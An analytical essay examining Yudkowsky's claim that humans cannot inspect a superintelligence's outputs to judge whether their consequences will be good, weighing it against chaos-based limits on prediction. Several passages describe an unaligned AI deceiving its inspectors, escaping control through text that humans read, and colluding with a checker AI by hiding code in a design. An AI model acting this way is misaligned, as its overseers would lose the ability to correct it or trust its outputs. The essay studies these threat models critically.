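# Whether the real world makes the consequences of a superintelligent AI's actions opaque to humans

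## What the question is

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher, has argued for two decades that advanced AI could end humanity. His essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 5 June 2022, sets out 43 numbered points on why he expects the first AI much more capable than people to kill them. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine that can reason about any subject as people can. In item 29, Yudkowsky writes that an AGI's outputs go through "a huge, not-fully-known-to-us domain (the real world)" before they take effect, and that human beings "cannot inspect an AGI's output to determine whether the consequences will be good."

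The claim matters because inspection is the obvious safeguard. A drug or chip design proposed by an AI has no effect until somebody acts on it, so people can inspect it first. If inspection lets them predict the consequences well enough, they can use even an AI they distrust. But inspection won't be enough for the proposals with the most at stake if Yudkowsky is right.

Yudkowsky's wording is more careful than some later versions of it. He wrote that the world is not fully known "to us", which implies that it is partly known and ties the gap to current human knowledge. The stronger word "opaque" comes from a summary of his list. In August 2022, eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published their reactions to every item on the list (alignment is the work of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend). *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin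 arguments* gives each item a label and a short summary, and labels item 29 "Real world is an opaque domain". The team apologised for some inevitable misrepresentation in the summaries, and mentioned that some of the eight had responded to the summaries and others to Yudkowsky's text. Yudkowsky himself uses "opaque" in item 33, to describe the matrices of numbers inside a language model. Applied to the world, the word is convenient but suggests that humans know nothing about it, which he did not write.

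### Terms

A superintelligence is an AI much better than the best humans at nearly every kind of thinking, including planning and science. A chess program on an ordinary phone beats the world champion at one game; a superintelligence would have a lead of that sort in almost everything people do by thinking. Yudkowsky writes "AGI" in item 29, but item 28 makes plain that he has in mind a system smarter than its operators in whatever field they use it. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, define the word more generously still. Their superintelligence has as much computing power and memory as one likes, and only the laws of physics constrain it. The definition suits their purpose, because whatever defeats such a mind also defeats every weaker one. (It does not work in reverse: a real machine may fail at things their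 ideal one could do.)

An output is anything an AI emits that can affect the world, such as text, code, a design or a command to a machine. If a chatbot writes a recipe, the recipe is an output, and the dinner someone cooks from it and any food poisoning it causes are consequences.

An output is opaque to humans if they cannot tell, from the output and what they know, whether its consequences will be good. A doctor's prescription is opaque to most patients. They can read the drug's name and dose, but they cannot tell whether the tablets will interact badly with the ones they already take. A pharmacist usually can, so opacity depends on who is reading and decreases as the reader learns.

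A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially until prediction fails. This can happen without true randomness, because small unmeasured differences are enough. Weather is a familiar example. Forecasts work well for a few days, but after about ten, according to Heninger and Johnson, the big simulations do worse than a guess from the place's historical climate records. The time after which a forecast is no better than such a guess is the system's prediction horizon. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, an essay that accepts these limits on prediction but disputes how much safety they provide, puts the horizon for weather at two weeks.

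### Two kinds of ignorance

People can fail to know a consequence for two quite different reasons, and Yudkowsky does not separate them in item 29.

Sometimes the missing fact can be discovered, and a better reasoner would know it. In 2015 Yudkowsky wrote *Cognitive uncontainability*, a short article for the explanatory website Arbital about agents that can win by means their opponents never imagined. A companion piece, *Strong uncontainability*, gives the example of asking someone from the tenth century how to cool a house. That person could make sensible suggestions, such as moving somewhere colder or diverting a stream through the living room. But the blueprint of an air conditioner would not look like an answer to them, because the design relies on a relation between pressure and temperature that nobody then knew. Yudkowsky returned to the air conditioner in item 36. People can also have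 the relevant facts but be unable to reason from them to the consequences. Anyone can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon, yet most people cannot work out where a grandmaster's move leads.

In other cases nobody can know what an action will lead to. Heninger and Johnson list sources of small uncertainties: the limited precision of instruments, numerical error in calculations, outside forces that the model leaves out, heat, and quantum effects. Better instruments and bigger computers can reduce some of these uncertainties, but not all of them. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits how exactly anyone can know the state of an atom, and a chaotic system can amplify uncertainty from the atomic scale to the scale of everyday objects. Past that point, more intelligence does not help anyone predict the particular course of events, although it may still help predict the statistics.

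A single system can contain both kinds. A better forecaster could know more than we do about the weather a few days from now, but probably no forecaster could know whether it will rain on a particular afternoon a year from now. Whether an AI could know things about a chaotic system that its overseers do not therefore depends partly on how far ahead it has to predict, and in how much detail.

The distinction matters because only one kind of opacity gives the AI an advantage. If the AI knows something its overseers do not, it can choose an output for an effect they will not notice, and Yudkowsky's argument depends on this. If no reasoner can predict the consequences, the AI cannot aim at a particular result either. The overseers still cannot tell how the output will turn out, but they face a possible accident rather than a plan that exploits their ignorance.

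Some stories about AI blur this distinction. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) opens with one in which an AI shut in a box makes a remark to its user, who then takes a slightly different tone with the next person he meets, which sets off a chain of events that no mere human could understand. To plan this, the AI would have to forecast each person's reaction along the chain, and some of those forecasts may be impossible for any mind. Item 29 requires much less, only that the AI knows some facts relevant to its output that the people inspecting the output do not.

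### How strong the claim is

Item 29 has three possible readings. The weakest is that humans miss some of the consequences of what a superintelligence produces. Few people would deny this, since humans miss some of the consequences of what humans produce. Lawsen (2022), in *Thoughts on 'List of Lethalities'*, accepts item 28, that people cannot foresee all of a powerful AI's options, but replies that the good plans never depended on doing so. He gives the same reply to item 29. A stronger reading is that humans cannot certify an output as safe by inspecting it. The strongest is that humans can learn nothing useful about the consequences in advance (unlimited opacity).

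The text supports the claim about certification. Yudkowsky says in his second sentence that humans cannot determine whether the output is safe by inspecting it. This is a much stronger claim than that humans would overlook details, because someone can overlook many side effects and still judge correctly that the output is safe.

"Certify" may suggest a higher standard than Yudkowsky has in mind. In the preamble to the list, he says that he is not asking for proof or certainty, and that he would accept a powerful AGI with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. If the same standard applies to item 29, his claim is more ambitious than it first appears, because it means that inspection cannot establish even something as crude as "this will not kill nearly everybody".

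The claim also needs a limit that he leaves unstated, because it is not true of every output. Yudkowsky grants in *Strong uncontainability* that no agent, however clever, can surprise us at tic-tac-toe, at least while the game is a formal one with no real opponent to manipulate. *Rich domain*, another article in the series, defines a domain as rich, relative to our own intelligence, if its space of possible strategies is too large and irregular for us to find all the best ones, and if the rules we know do not easily let us rule out that an event will happen or that someone could reach a goal. The article's spectrum of domains runs from poor to rich and starts with tic-tac-toe as pure logic, before chess and go. Tic-tac-toe played in the real world comes after both, presumably because a player can distract or bribe the opponent. The human brain and the Internet come next, and the real world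 is last.

On this account, people may know many of a domain's rules and still be unable to use them to exclude the outcome they fear. This seems a fair reading of "not-fully-known". It still allows some rules to exclude outcomes. *Strong uncontainability* gives the example that no intelligence could turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive chemicals, because people know enough chemistry to exclude it. The claim about certification is therefore best read as covering outputs that work through the rich parts of the world, and in item 30 Yudkowsky focuses on the most powerful of these.

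Little that Yudkowsky wrote supports the claim that this opacity is unlimited. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, later published a revised version of the list that keeps the wording of item 29 and the preamble's warning that none of the difficulties is a claim about what is impossible in principle. He supposes that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. His complaint is about what people know now and about having to succeed on the first try that counts.

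He had also argued against this kind of helplessness long before. In his October 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he does not know. He cannot predict whether the car will turn left or right at any junction, but he is sure before he gets in that it will reach the airport. A later article, *Vingean uncertainty*, names this state of mind after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. It argues that as an agent gets smarter than we are, we become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about where they will lead.

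The article uses a thought experiment to show that these are separate kinds of knowledge. Suppose you play Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and at each turn you write down how likely you think each of its possible moves is. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with exactly those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both players, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. You therefore can't get your prediction of the outcome from your move forecasts alone. Yudkowsky adds that this rules out the idea that we "can know nothing about beings smarter than ourselves".

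However, as he says in the airport essay, all these forecasts require knowing the agent's goal. The passenger must know that the driver wants him to catch his flight, and the chess player must know that Deep Blue is trying to win. Someone who knows only that an agent is skilled can predict only that it will get what it wants, whatever that is. The airport and chess examples are therefore good evidence against unlimited opacity, but they do not weaken the claim about certification, because a person can read an AI's design for a drug without learning what the AI wanted the drug to do.

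### Consequences and inner workings

What an AI wants is a separate question, about the inside of the system. Present AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers that a training process adjusted and no programmer wrote. Interpretability is the attempt to work out what those numbers do. Yudkowsky doubts it in items 25 to 27 and item 33, where he argues that nobody knows what goes on in the matrices, that training a system against a detector of bad thoughts partly trains it to have thoughts the detector misses, and that its concepts may be utterly foreign to ours. Items 28 to 31 are about outputs and what people can tell from them. The two groups are easy to confuse because he put both in one section of the list, under a heading about transparency and interpretability.

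People can understand how a machine chooses its outputs without being able to predict or judge them, and they can sometimes judge an output without knowing how the machine produced it. The programmers of Deep Blue understood how it chose its moves but could not say in advance what it would play. A person who doesn't know how a program found the two factors of a large number can still check the answer by multiplying them. Even if everyone could read an AI's good intentions off its circuits, it might propose something with consequences that its overseers could not judge and that it had itself misjudged.

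Progress on one problem may still help with the other. One member of the DeepMind team mostly agreed with item 29, but thought people who cannot evaluate consequences directly might be able to do so by evaluating the AI's reasoning. A colleague strongly agreed with the item and considered it most important where people cannot easily observe a consequence or trace it to its cause. The colleague thought this was normal in many of the domains that matter.

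### The positions

There are three main positions on item 29. Yudkowsky holds the opacity view, that people cannot tell by inspecting a superintelligence's output whether the result will be good, because the output acts through a world that the AI understands better than they do. The limits view is that the world also limits what the AI can do, through chaos, incomplete or false data, and physical work that more thinking cannot speed up. The checking view is that people can often recognise a good output that they could never have produced themselves.

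## The case that humans cannot foresee the consequences

Yudkowsky states the opacity view in two sentences in item 29 and does not argue for it there. His reasons are in the items around it, mainly 28, 30 and 36. Laid out as steps, they come to roughly this:

1. A superintelligence considers options that people would never think of, and they cannot go through all of those options in their heads (item 28).
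2. If a plan achieves something people cannot do by themselves, it depends on some fact about the world that they do not know (item 30).
3. People who lack a fact that a plan depends on cannot use their own knowledge to work out all of the plan's results (items 30 and 36).
4. The results they miss may be the ones that decide whether the plan is good. (Yudkowsky leaves this step unstated.)
5. Therefore people cannot tell, by inspecting such a plan, whether its consequences will be good (item 29).

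The number of options the AI considers matters less than one might expect. If it considers a million designs and hands over one, people only have to judge that one. Similarly, a locksmith may try a thousand keys before he finds one that fits, but his customer only has to see whether that key opens the door.

The argument depends mostly on the step from premise 2 to premise 3. Yudkowsky supports premise 2 with the modest claim that the AI knows, "at the least", that some series of actions leads to the world we want, which we did not know before. This is true almost by definition, since people who already knew it would not need the AI. But this kind of ignorance can end as soon as people see the answer. Someone stuck on a sudoku does not know that a particular grid solves it, yet if a friend shows her the grid, she can confirm it in a minute using rules she already knew. Premise 3 holds only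 if the plan depends on something people still do not know after reading it.

There are also two unstated assumptions. The first, in premise 3, is that people have only the output and their own knowledge to go on, with no explanation, trial run or help from another machine. The second is behind premise 4, which is alarming mainly if the AI considered the gaps in people's knowledge when it chose its plan.

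### Expecting a win without predicting the moves

The idea behind premise 1 is much older than the list. Vernor Vinge once tried to write something close to a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. *Vingean uncertainty* opens with his account of the rejection letter from the editor John Campbell, which began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* makes the same point about machines. Anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making those moves. So programmers who want a superhuman chess program have to give up predicting its moves without a machine's help, even as they become more confident that it will win.

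An opponent should also draw different conclusions from a surprising move by Deep Blue than from one by its random twin, RandomBlue. Suppose you expected Deep Blue to play move x and it plays z. Deep Blue plays the move that it estimates has the highest expected value, so you now know that it rated z above x and every other move. Most likely it has seen something you missed, and you should expect to lose sooner. If RandomBlue plays the same move, it has only picked at random a move that you were right to think poor, and you should expect to win sooner.

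People usually check a design by looking for parts that seem wrong. This is unreliable when the designer is much better than they are, because a part that seems wrong may be the cleverest one. An inspector also can't tell from the design whether an odd part is an improvement, as it probably is if the designer shares the inspector's goals, or a way for the designer to achieve a different goal.

Still, an inspector can draw some conclusions from a machine's parts. *Vingean uncertainty* also gives the example of people who find a giant alien machine and do not know its purpose. They could guess from its metal pipes that the builders needed something that keeps its shape, and from its superconducting cables that they needed to move electrical power efficiently. Similarly, an inspector who found a large power supply in the plans for a medicine dispenser would have a good reason to stop, whatever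 the AI intended.

Critics of this view also have some evidence from chess. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that superhuman programs rediscovered many of the openings that people already played. The programs control the centre and protect the king as people do, only better and more consistently. The accuracy of play in world championship games also did not jump in the 2000s or 2010s, when players could learn from such programs. If other fields are like chess, a superintelligence's plans may look like very good human plans.

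The evidence fairly shows that people can often see the point of a superhuman move in a game whose rules they know completely, although they still lose. But it has little bearing on plans that work by a rule people have never heard of, and Yudkowsky's argument depends on plans of that kind.

### What Yampolskiy proves

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, tries to prove the chess observation formally. He argues by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person could accurately predict its decisions.

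If "predict" means predicting every decision by unaided thought, the proof is sound enough, but it shows only that a person will miss at least one decision. She might still get ninety-nine in a hundred right, and she would surely get the easy ones. For example, she could predict that a superintelligence that wants to give the square root of 144 will say 12. The proof also omits the condition that she has no help from a machine. If she ran a second copy of the program on the same inputs, she could predict its decisions without being any cleverer.

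The larger problem with using Yampolskiy's result to support item 29 is that it concerns whether people can predict what an AI will do before it does it. In item 29, the AI has already produced its output, and people have it in front of them. A chess player who could never have predicted Deep Blue's next move can see it once it is on the board, but she may not see where it leads. The proof doesn't address that second difficulty, so it supports premise 1 but has no bearing on premise 3.

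Yampolskiy also appeals to Rice's theorem, the computer science result that no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will show a given non-trivial behaviour. But people can still settle the question for particular programs, and engineers do so for some safety-critical software. The theorem would bear more directly on item 29 if people had to judge any program an AI might send them, but they are free to refuse the ones they cannot analyse.

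He is more careful in the text than in the title. He uses "unpredictability" to mean that people cannot "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of such a system, and he allows that they may still do better than chance. He also gives several pages to writers who think much is predictable. One is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who expected a superintelligence to spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Others are Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some physical processes can be predicted if one ignores the small-scale details, even though predicting them in full detail requires simulating every step.

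At the end, however, Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability makes "100% safe AI" permanently impossible. That does not follow from the proof. The passenger in Yudkowsky's airport story could not predict a single turn but was still safe in the car. Yampolskiy repeated the proof a year later in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), with the same caveat about statistics and no new steps.

### More options than any list

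There is also a reason to doubt inspection that doesn't depend on how clever the AI is. In a 2015 article for Arbital, Yudkowsky calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain if people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds. A strong chess program is uncontainable to a novice within the game, but not in the wider world, where the novice knows it won't reach out and knock the board over.

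He adds that an AI less competent than people can still surprise them if it searches possibilities that they find hard to search. *Rich domain* mentions an evolutionary algorithm, a program that improves designs by variation and selection, which built a radio out of transistors to get a clock circuit. An engineer who read the wiring diagram as a clock would probably have called the circuit broken.

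Consequences are harder to foresee when the game takes place in a real room. *real is rich*, from the same series, lists ways to win a real game of chess. A player could annoy the opponent, bribe him with candy, drug him, switch pieces while he looks away, or tamper with the cameras so that he seems to have cheated. The last entry is to get whatever winning was supposed to bring by "some entirely different path", which leaves the list open-ended. Similarly, a safety inspector who checks every item on a list of known dangers learns nothing about the dangers that nobody wrote down.

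The article also proposes that we assume at least a one-in-three chance that any superintelligence is uncontainable if its options are more complicated than those of a machine that only reports what can be proved in standard set theory. The figure is meant to give "almost all real-world problems" a definite meaning, and the article does not derive it. A one-in-three chance is enough to worry about, but it is a much weaker claim than the unqualified "cannot" in item 29, which Yudkowsky wrote in 2022.

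### The air conditioner

Premise 3 needs a plan that stays opaque after people have read it, and in item 36 Yudkowsky supplies one. Show the design of an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century, he writes, and that person will not understand from it why the air comes out cold. (His older articles set the same scene in the tenth century or the eleventh.)

The machine moves a fluid around a closed loop of pipe. A compressor squeezes the fluid as a gas, which heats it. The hot gas runs through a coil outside the room, loses heat to the outside air and turns to liquid. It then passes through a narrow valve into a stretch of pipe at much lower pressure, where it starts to boil and becomes very cold. A fan blows the room's air over this cold stretch, the fluid absorbs the air's heat, and the compressor squeezes it again.

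A good craftsman of the time knew pipes, pumps and bellows, so he could learn quite a lot from the drawing. He could see that the pipe forms a closed loop, that something pushes fluid round it, and that something else pushes air across it. He could work out the device's size and notice that it has no place for ice and no inlet for water from a stream. He could also tell from how carefully the parts fit that somebody had designed it for a purpose.

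He could not learn from the drawing that the machine cools the room. The cooling depends on how a fluid's temperature changes with its pressure, and on an electric current being able to drive a motor, and the drawing shows neither. If anything, he might expect the room to get warmer, because machinery that works hard gets hot. If his best idea for cooling a house were to run stream water through it, he might also wrongly suppose that no one can make a room colder than the stream. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* makes the general point that if we might not recognise an agent's solution, we may not be able to put a low ceiling on how well it could do.

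If somebody switches the machine on for him, he learns within a few minutes that one side blows cold air and the other hot. After a week he knows how cold the room gets and whether the machine runs through the night. He still does not know why it works, so he cannot predict what would happen if he built it ten times as large or filled the pipe with water.

A trial also reveals only the effects that appear while it runs and where someone is looking. From the 1930s, manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators and air conditioners because the gases did not burn and were hardly poisonous. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. By then engineers had run the machines for four decades and understood them thoroughly. The craftsman's ignorance is an extreme case, but people who know exactly how a machine works can also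 miss its most important consequence.

The air conditioner example assumes that nobody explains the design. In the 2015 article, the reader sees the sketch "without running the air conditioner or explaining how it worked", and *Strong uncontainability* also describes an observer who has not heard the further background facts. A patient teacher could supply those facts, starting by having the craftsman squeeze air in a stout syringe and feel it warm. The example therefore shows that a design alone can be opaque, but not that it would remain opaque once explained.

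How reassuring this is depends on who is explaining. If the AI supplies the explanation, that is one more output to check. People can test its separate claims, and an experiment with a syringe would expose a lie about gases and pressure. An omission is harder to catch, because nothing prompts people to test for an effect that nobody has mentioned. *Strong uncontainability* also leaves open whether there are useful things that no one could explain to us at all, just as no one could explain an air conditioner to a chimpanzee.

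The argument that humans still cannot foresee a superintelligence's methods generalises from history. People in the tenth century could not have foreseen the methods of the twentieth, although they were equally human, and every age has probably thought it knew the real laws of nature. Against this, *Strong uncontainability* mentions the Fermi paradox, which is that we see no sign of other civilisations although the universe seems to have room for many. If undiscovered physics allowed something like faster-than-light travel, their absence would be even harder to explain, which is weak evidence against such surprises.

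This seems right about basic physics, but it is much less reassuring about cells or minds, where people know most of the underlying laws but cannot calculate what follows from them. In item 36, Yudkowsky moves from air conditioners to brains. He cites optical illusions, hypnosis, and the afterimages from a bright light as signs of how little we understand about what an input can do to a person.

### An AI that wants to mislead

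Nobody in the air conditioner story means any harm. The craftsman cannot tell what the machine will do, but if he builds it, he gets a cool room. Yudkowsky's argument for catastrophe also requires the AI to be unaligned, and in item 30 he compares it to an unaligned human "as smart as yourself and trying to fool you". If the AI is trying to fool people, the effects they overlook are no longer a random sample of side effects.

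This assumption is reasonable here because the question is whether people could safely use an AI they distrust by checking its work. They would have little need for such a strict check on an AI they had good reason to trust. But the assumption also means that the argument gives no reason to think a well-meaning AI's plans would usually turn out badly.

The brain example also makes checking part of the problem, because reading an output lets it affect the reader. In item 10, Yudkowsky says that producing outputs that humans look at is probably enough for a much smarter AI to escape human control. On this view, longer and more careful inspection gives the AI more chances to influence the inspector. The worry is strongest for free text and weakest for something like a formal proof that a simple program can check without anyone reading it. *Strong uncontainability* treats it as an open question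 whether people could restrict an AI's outputs so tightly that it could not influence human psychology.

Yudkowsky responds to some of the possible sources of help that premise 3 leaves out. He argues that a trial run is no use if the first failure kills everyone. He also doubts that using a second AI as a checker would solve the problem. In item 35 of MIRI's version of his list, he imagines an AI that designs tiny machines and whose hidden goal is to make staples, and another that checks the designs and whose hidden goal is to make paperclips. The designer could hide in its design the code for a new superintelligence that would divide the universe between them. The checker would see the code and approve the design without the humans noticing. This scenario requires both AIs to be unaligned and able to read and rely on each other's commitments. It is a warning about very advanced systems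 more than a general objection to using one program to check another.

### Why a plan people could check would be too weak

If inspection fails only for the strangest outputs, people might stick to the ones they understand. Yudkowsky replies in item 30 by linking an AI's usefulness to its opacity.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument starts from the idea of a pivotal act, one action large enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His standard example is to burn all the GPUs, the chips that companies use to train AI. He does not recommend this, but uses it as a slight overestimate of how powerful the act would have to be. He argues that nobody can do such a thing today, since otherwise there would be no need to wait for AI. An AI that made it possible would therefore have to use something people do not know, and they could not trace all the effects of its plan. If they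 could trace every effect in advance, the AI would be much weaker than they are in that field, and too weak to perform a pivotal act. He concludes that no AI output is both strong enough to save the world and safe to use after humans check it.

The argument has a gap between its two halves, because people can check some outputs that they could not have invented, as with the sudoku. Yudkowsky knows this, and claims that no pivotal act is among those outputs. But item 30 does not derive this claim from the rest of the argument. The claim rests on nobody having named a suitable act, so one good example would refute it.

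Zvi Mowshowitz, an American blogger broadly sympathetic to the list, went through all of it in *On AGI Ruin* and found the same gap. (He warns that he does not work in AI safety and lacks the technical background.) On item 28, he agrees that people cannot check every possibility the AI considers, but asks whether it is obvious that they cannot foresee the consequences of what it finally proposes. His example is mathematics. An AI might be far better than Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, and prove things in ways Tao never considered, while occasionally cheating on a step. Tao could still read the proofs and say correctly which ones hold up. Mowshowitz thinks many practical problems are similar, but he excludes protein folding and nanotechnology, the field from which Yudkowsky takes his usual example of how an AI could kill everyone.

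He accepts item 29 for outputs that matter enough. He adds that a record of good judgement on the outputs we can assess is no evidence about the ones we cannot. This rules out the natural plan of building trust on easy cases and then extending it to hard ones.

Mowshowitz calls item 30 "the rub of the whole section". If it is true, people who want a pivotal act will have to trust an AI they have no reason to trust. He finds it highly plausible, but is not convinced, that there is no way around this. He gives little weight to the public failure to find a checkable pivotal act, because those who have searched may share the same blind spots, and anyone who found one would have good reasons to keep quiet, as he says he would himself. This weakens Yudkowsky's evidence but gives no positive reason to believe that such an act exists. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, rejects item 30 outright,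 because in his experience checking research is much easier than producing it.

A second weakness is that Yudkowsky takes "not something we can go do right now" to mean that people lack the knowledge. People may also be unable to do something because they have too few skilled workers or too little time, or because no government would permit it. Yudkowsky himself says that every pivotal act he knows of is outside the range of what people can respectably propose. An AI that supplied only labour would relieve the shortage of workers without knowing anything its overseers could not understand.

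### The restatement of 2025

Yudkowsky returned to the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. By then the dispute had shifted to whether people could check an AI's proposed solution to alignment, since several AI companies hoped to have AIs do the research that would make later AIs safe.

The book's main objection to using AI to solve alignment is that it would take "an AI smart enough to exceed humanity's geniuses", and nobody should build or trust such an AI until alignment is solved. Its authors rank the difficulty of checking the AI's solution as a secondary argument, which they make in an online supplement, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*. The supplement argues that scientists have made only a little progress in seventy years on understanding intelligence well enough to craft it. On this argument,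 an AI that could complete that work would be clever enough to deceive them, and researchers so far from a solution would be very unlikely to tell a correct one from an incorrect one, or an honest one from a trap.

Suppose developers send an AI's proposal back each time they find a flaw, until they get a version in which they see nothing wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this may happen because the proposal has become too complicated for the developers to find its flaws. The procedure selects for the absence of visible flaws. This is the best addition to the 2022 argument, because it explains how honest, repeated checking could make people more confident without making them safer. The point is weaker where checkers can require simple proposals and reject any they cannot follow.

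They also argue that the field already fails to tell good alignment plans from bad ones, even though the plans come from humans who are not trying to fool anyone and there are years to think them over. But they are quite sure that the plans they criticise are bad, so they must believe that some people can recognise a bad plan. They can answer that rejecting a bad plan is easier than certifying a good one, and that companies may not listen to the people who can do either. They illustrate the second point with passwords. Several ordinary words in a row are easier to remember and far harder for a machine to guess than a short string of symbols, and the author of the old official guidelines has apologised for recommending the symbols, yet banks still insisted on them in 2025. In that example, institutions ignore knowledge that plenty of people have, which is a different problem from opacity and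 would need a different remedy.

A reply on the Alignment Forum, *if anyone builds it everyone will plausibly be fine 2*, suggests that the passage about exceeding humanity's geniuses "might be a key difference in perspectives". On this view, nobody needs an AI of that kind, because it would be enough to have AI agents that people can trust with machine-learning research tasks of about a year each, perhaps thousands of them.

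This challenges premise 2. If a large amount of ordinary research could solve alignment, the AIs could do work that people could have done themselves with more time, and human experts would know enough to check any one piece of it. The experts could not read everything, so they would still need grounds for trust, but they would not be in the craftsman's position. Yudkowsky and Soares anticipate this argument and reply that a merely human-level AI, if it were honest, would say that it could not solve the problem either. They expect a solution to require an insight beyond anyone now alive, while their critic expects it to require a great many years of competent work. The case for opacity is much stronger if Yudkowsky and Soares are right.

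## The case that chaos limits the AI as well

In a 2023 investigation for AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson argue that some predictions are beyond any intelligence that has to obey the laws of physics, including a superintelligence. They think people often assume that a superintelligence would be something like the intelligence the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined in 1814. Laplace wrote that an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the state of everything at one instant would be uncertain of nothing and would see the future as clearly as the past.

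They accept that a superintelligence could far outdo people at many tasks, but they are interested in tasks with a "low ceiling", which even the best possible mind would do badly. They focus on forecasting because one would expect a superintelligence to have an unusually large advantage there. If they are right, parts of the world that Yudkowsky describes as not fully known to us are not fully knowable to the AI either.

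Laplace's intelligence needs exact knowledge of the present, which nobody has. Heninger and Johnson point out that in a chaotic system, nearly correct knowledge gives a nearly correct forecast only for a while.

### How quickly errors grow

Suppose a forecaster's picture of a system is wrong by a small amount d. If the system is chaotic, the error after a time t is roughly

d × e^(λt)

where e is about 2.718 and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which errors grow. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest one the forecaster can tolerate, so the prediction horizon is

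T = ln(tolerance / d) / λ

The forecast horizon grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision. An instrument ten times as precise adds about 2.3/λ to the horizon, and the next tenfold improvement adds the same amount again. To double the horizon, the forecaster has to square the ratio of tolerance to error. Someone who measures to one part in a thousand would have to measure to one part in a million, and doubling the horizon again would require one part in a trillion. Heninger and Johnson call these logarithmic returns.

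A superintelligence could make d smaller, with better sensors or by inferring more from the same data. It could not reduce λ by thinking, because λ is a property of the system. (It might do so by acting on the system, and critics of the argument reply that steering does not need long-range prediction.)

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

AI Impacts uses pinball as an example of a game in which nobody can plan far ahead. A simplified table has three round discs, each 2 cm in radius, at the corners of a triangle, with 5 cm gaps between them. The ball rolls without friction and loses no speed when it bounces, and the goal is to keep it among the discs for as long as possible.

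Suppose two balls roll towards a disc side by side, a tiny distance d apart. Because the disc is curved, they hit it at points where its surface faces slightly different directions. If they hit it nearly head-on, those directions differ by an angle of d/R, where R is the disc's radius. A bounce doubles the difference, so the balls leave at an angle of 2d/R to each other. After they cross the gap L to the next disc, they are 2Ld/R apart, which is 5d on this table. The error therefore grows about fivefold at each collision, and faster if the ball strikes a disc at a glancing angle.

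In the formula, λ is then ln(5), or about 1.61 per collision. If a player can place the ball to within 0.01 mm and wants to know its later position to within 1 cm, the error can grow a thousandfold, which takes ln(1,000)/ln(5), or about 4.3 collisions. Placing the ball to within the width of an atom, 10^-10 m, would be 100,000 times as precise but would extend the horizon by only about seven collisions, to about 11.4.

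The published calculation gives twelve collisions. It starts with an error the width of an atom and multiplies it by five at each collision, which makes it 2.4 cm after the twelfth. This is more than the radius of a disc, so the ball might miss the next disc. The two figures agree, since the error passes 1 cm between the eleventh collision and the twelfth.

The fivefold figure is slightly too low because it ignores that the two balls already approach the next disc at different angles after the first bounce. Including this raises the factor to nearly seven for a ball that bounces straight back and forth between two discs, and lowers the horizon to between nine and ten collisions. However, the uncertainty principle would let someone locate the centre of an 80-gram steel ball to much less than the width of an atom. For a ball rolling at about a metre a second, a rough calculation with the fivefold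 factor puts the quantum limit at a little over twenty collisions. The argument still holds after both corrections, because even a huge mistake about the starting error changes the horizon by only a few bounces.

Even with perfect measurements, the forecaster would have to isolate the system from everything else. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025), an essay on what a superintelligence could not know, cites the physicist Michael Berry's calculation that the gravity of a single electron at the edge of the observable universe makes the molecules in a box of gas unpredictable after about fifty collisions. The gravity of people standing near a billiard table has the same effect on ideal balls after six or seven collisions.

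The essay adds a separate limit that would apply even to a forecaster with perfect inputs. Some processes may have no shortcut, so the only way to learn the result is to run every step. Its main example is chess, whose rules people know completely. DeepMind trained a neural network to judge positions without looking ahead. The network played fast games at grandmaster level but was weaker than the searching program that had supplied its training data. The essay treats this gap as a sign that there is no full shortcut, but the network's grandmaster-level play seems to be at least equally good evidence that very useful shortcuts exist. The essay also concedes that the relevant theorems concern the worst case, and that when no shortcut is known, there is seldom a proof that none exists.

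People can work out how often pinballs of that kind escape within ten bounces, even when nobody can predict where a particular ball will be. Heninger and Johnson agree that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable, but they mention two exceptions. In some systems, the statistics drift unpredictably. Others can settle into quite different patterns depending on how they start, so a forecaster who cannot measure the start well enough does not know which statistics to use.

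### How far ahead anyone can forecast the weather

Weather forecasting is a good test of the argument because forecasters have spent decades improving their instruments and computers. Heninger and Johnson observe that short-range forecasts have improved at a roughly steady rate, which is what we would expect from the formula. They guess that this is because computer power has grown exponentially while the problem gets exponentially harder with each extra day forecast.

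The usual estimate of the limit is about two weeks. According to *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025), the figure comes from a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days, which implied this limit. People generally credit the estimate to the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz, but by this account it is slightly older.

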